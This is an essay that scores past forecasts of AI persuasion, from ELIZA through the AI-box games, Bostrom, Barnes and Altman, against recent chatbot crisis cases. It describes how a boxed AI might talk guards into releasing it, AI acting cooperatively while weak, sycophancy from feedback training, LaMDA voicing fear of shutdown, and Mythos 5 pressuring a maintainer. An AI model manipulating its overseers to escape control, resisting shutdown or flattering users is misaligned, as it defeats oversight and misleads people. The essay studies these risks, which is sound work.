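Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed ELIZA, the first chatbot, between 1964 and 1966 (IEEE Spectrum, *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*). The program searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and applied a template attached to it (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). In "It seems that you hate me", it could recognise only "you" and "me", so it kept the word between them and replied, "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it typed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark.

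Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats. Users assumed the question had a purpose and credited ELIZA with understanding it didn't have. Some were very hard to convince that it wasn't human. ELIZA showed how easily a computer can create an illusion of understanding, and Weizenbaum warned that "a certain danger lurks there". In 1966 he worried that people were increasingly basing important decisions on computer output.

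In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote that his secretary had watched him build the chatbot ELIZA for months, yet asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

Weizenbaum was right that people would credit a chatbot with a mind. All 19 users whose logs Moore and colleagues studied treated their chatbot as sentient at some point. But Weizenbaum used "delusional" to describe the mistaken belief that the program understood its user, which is much milder than a delusion in the psychiatric sense. No experiment has shown that a few minutes with a chatbot can produce a psychiatric delusion.

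Weizenbaum didn't foresee that chatbots would flatter their users. In his sample conversation, the user remarks that ELIZA doesn't argue with her. He hoped that a later version would detect people's contradictions and rationalisations, so that talking to it would often lead to arguments. Companies that trained chatbots on users' approval moved them in nearly the opposite direction, towards flattery.

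### The AI-box games

In 2002, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with people who wanted to keep a powerful AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. He thought a superhuman AI would persuade someone to release it. They replied that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI.

The rules that Yudkowsky published after two games require the guard, or gatekeeper, to keep talking for an agreed time, usually at least two hours. The gatekeeper can resist in any way, including by being illogical or simply refusing. The AI player can lie but can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to release the AI. Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

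Yudkowsky won the first two games, in which he had agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 and $20 if he lost. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He reports in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* that he played three more games, won one, lost two and stopped because he disliked how losing affected him. Even if these five games were a fair sample, three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 23% to 88%.

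Other players have had mixed results. AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 trials by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. It says he and Yudkowsky both won often but not always. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage describes winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper, but considers any AI victory "a statistical anomaly". The title of *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* records another AI victory. The AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*.

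Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also means that nobody can check why it worked. A gatekeeper might have given in because of an argument that would also move a real guard, or because losing would make other people take the danger more seriously. Yudkowsky says only that he used no special trick and "did it the hard way". He fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

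The rules leave out some of a real guard's best protections. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The gatekeeper also has sole authority over the decision and can't consult friends or a committee. A commenter on the frustrated AI player's post noted that a real guard could sleep on an argument and discuss it with other smart people. An AI would need to be released only once, so it could succeed even if the guard wanted to let it out only briefly. Delay might well have helped the gatekeeper who lost to Tuxedage. That gatekeeper described having gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out, and later no longer stood by the decision.

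The games suggest that some people who expect to resist won't. They can't show how a trained guard would do against a superhuman AI, because a human player with two hours is a poor substitute for one.

### Forecasts from 2014 to 2023

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have. An AI with this power could recruit human supporters, talk its way past its gatekeepers, and influence governments and organisations. The AI in his account has a goal and a long-term plan, and behaves cooperatively while it is too weak to succeed. Some users have since worked hard on behalf of chatbots, but nobody has shown that a chatbot planned this.

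Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, focused more on how people would use persuasive software. In 2020, he imagined chatbots with millions of daily users, which companies would first optimise for engagement and might later retrain to promote an ideology. He expected gradual progress and improving defences, not mass insanity. He also thought many people would use such tools on themselves to become more committed to what they already believed.

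That last idea closely resembles the crisis cases, except that Kokotajlo's users would know what they were doing. His account of how the tools would work has been less accurate. He expected AI to learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which kind of person, but tailoring added very little in the short political experiments, though it might still matter over months.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) contains the most checkable forecasts. Barnes, an AI safety researcher, defined three systems and thought they might be possible in five to ten years.

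- A highly persuasive AI would talk to people who had been warned that it might lie and could fake evidence. Afterwards, about half would trust it more than any other source for at least a few days.
- A companion bot would form an emotional bond with about half its users after some months. It would influence their opinions about as much as a charismatic partner, and whoever ran it could choose the opinions.
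- An assistant bot would be so reliable on everyday matters that about half its users would trust its advice over their friends' and let it filter their news.

Barnes gave the three chances of 15%, 30% and 30% of being possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and called these numbers "very made-up". The five-to-ten-year period runs from late 2026 to late 2031, so it is too early to count any of the three as a failure. The evidence so far points against the prediction of a highly persuasive AI, since Smith and colleagues' warnings removed most of a chatbot's influence. But those conversations were short, and Barnes's prediction allowed people to talk for as long as they liked.

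Many people have clearly bonded with companion bots, but nobody has tested whether half of a typical group would. For anyone worried about manipulation, the most important part of that forecast is the ability to choose the user's opinions. The crisis cases support that part least, because a companion that mostly agrees with its user isn't conveying anyone else's views.

Barnes's most successful forecast, which had no probability attached, was that training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions, even if nobody was trying to build a persuasive AI. The post advised developers to avoid such training. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' ratings, closely matches the forecast.

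OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the best-known forecast. In a post of 25 October 2023, he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" (University of Birmingham, *Super-persuasive AI*). He added that this could "lead to some very strange outcomes" (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*).

AI has reached superhuman persuasion in one narrow sense, because it out-persuaded elite debaters in text conversations, mainly by writing more and faster. Altman defined neither threshold in his prediction, so we can't score "well before". Strange outcomes have certainly occurred, some involving his own company's product, but they didn't require better arguments than a person could make. No human flatterer could match how long the chatbot could keep talking, or how many people it could talk to at once.

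### Two early signs

In June 2022, The Washington Post reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He had been testing it for discriminatory or hateful language. Over months of conversation, it told him it was a person and was afraid of being switched off. He published transcripts and, by his own account, invited a lawyer to his home to represent LaMDA after it asked for one. Google rejected his conclusion, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and later dismissed him.

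Lemoine did much of what the forecasts describe. He had inside access, came to believe that the system had its own interests, and broke his employer's rules on its behalf. But there is no good evidence that LaMDA wanted anything. A language model trained on human writing, including science fiction, can easily produce text about fearing death when someone asks about its inner life. Lemoine also described his judgement as partly religious, so much of his conviction may have come from beliefs he already held.

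In January 2023, a writer using the name blaked published *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI* on the forum LessWrong. He knew how language models worked and had looked down on them. After several days of talking to a character on a companion service, he was in love with it and debating with it whether confining it was ethical. He thought he might have been unable to resist letting it out if it had been a truly general AI.

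Both episodes also suggest a prediction that technical knowledge won't reliably protect people. That has held up, since the users in Lopez's collection included successful software developers. It is still unclear how much such knowledge helps, because nobody has compared experts with non-experts who used chatbots equally heavily. Blaked's remark about release is weaker evidence, because he recovered, wrote a thoughtful account of the experience, and never had to decide whether to release anything.

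### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Who would be influenced | How fast and by what means | The AI's aim and ability | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, 1966 and 1976 | Normal people | Minutes, by seeming to understand | No aim; very simple | Right about the illusion; no good evidence that minutes can produce a psychiatric delusion |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | A guard determined to refuse | Hours, by any argument or trick | To get out; superhuman | Untested, though human players sometimes won |
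| Bostrom, 2014 | Guards, supporters and governments | No set time, by planned manipulation | Its own goal; superhuman | Some people helped chatbots, with no known plan behind it |
| Kokotajlo, 2020 | Large populations, including people using the tools on themselves | Years, by learning what works on whom | Its operator's ideology; less than general intelligence | Users did strengthen their own beliefs; tailoring has added little |
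| Barnes, 2021, on companions | About half of users | Months, through an emotional bond | Its operator's opinions; less than general intelligence | Bonds are real, but nobody has tested the rest |
| Barnes, 2021, on feedback | Ordinary customers | No set time, by saying what they want to hear | No aim; existing methods | Right |
| Altman, 2023 | Not stated | Not stated | No stated aim; superhuman at persuasion first | Right for short text debates; the order is too vague to score |
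| Implied by Lemoine and blaked, 2022–23 | People who understand the technology | Days to months, by seeming to be a person | No known aim; early chatbots | It has happened to others; the rate is unknown |

### Confirmed early, or not yet tested

The predictions that did best don't involve a scheming AI. Weizenbaum and Barnes reasoned from what people want from a conversation and what developers would reward. Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagined an AI overcoming resistance to pursue its own goal, which differs from the crisis cases in almost every respect. The chatbots in those cases had no evident plan, and they influenced people who kept coming back over weeks, mostly by agreeing with them. Allan Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT, while the minimum length of a box game was two hours.

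One can still argue that the cases confirmed the fear earlier than expected. Yudkowsky made his claim about a superhuman mind, while most of the documented harm involved GPT-4o, which was far less capable. If a model of that ability could contribute to a man giving up his medication and his friends, then it was wrong to think that words on a screen could never have such an effect, as the sceptics in 2002 often seemed to.

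But they actually said they could refuse if they had firmly decided to. The crisis cases provide little evidence about that claim, because few of the users were trying to refuse anything. Barnes made a similar distinction in 2021, arguing that evolution should have made people hard to manipulate in short conversations with someone they don't trust, while long relationships could have much larger effects. The crisis cases fit this distinction well. The distinction is also a reason to doubt that the cases confirm the box scenario, in which the guard distrusts the AI from the start.

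Mythos 5's failed attempt in July 2026 to pressure a software maintainer is the closest thing to a real test of that scenario. But the original scenario assumed an AI that had to talk its way out of confinement, and in this case the testers had given the model internet access themselves. Companies have also connected chatbots to the web and to hundreds of millions of people for commercial reasons, without any AI persuading them to do it.

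More recent warnings resemble the crisis cases more closely. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expects that trusting the AI will usually be in people's interest. It locates the danger in people failing to notice or investigate the few things that are wrong, rather than in a clever sales pitch. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the leaders of AI companies would be obvious targets, and unusually easy ones because they already expect AI to turn out well.

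If those accounts are right, a guard's determination may matter less than what he already hopes is true. Lemoine is the best evidence for this, since he was an insider and was persuaded without a superhuman argument. But his case also shows that a system that persuaded one such person would still have had to get past everyone else, which the box games leave out. He couldn't release LaMDA on his own authority, his employer disagreed with him, and he lost his access because of his campaign.

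On balance, the cases confirm an old worry that people readily trust a machine that seems to understand them. They barely test whether a hostile AI could talk an unwilling guard into releasing it, but they do cast some doubt on that scenario's assumption that the guard will want to keep the AI contained.
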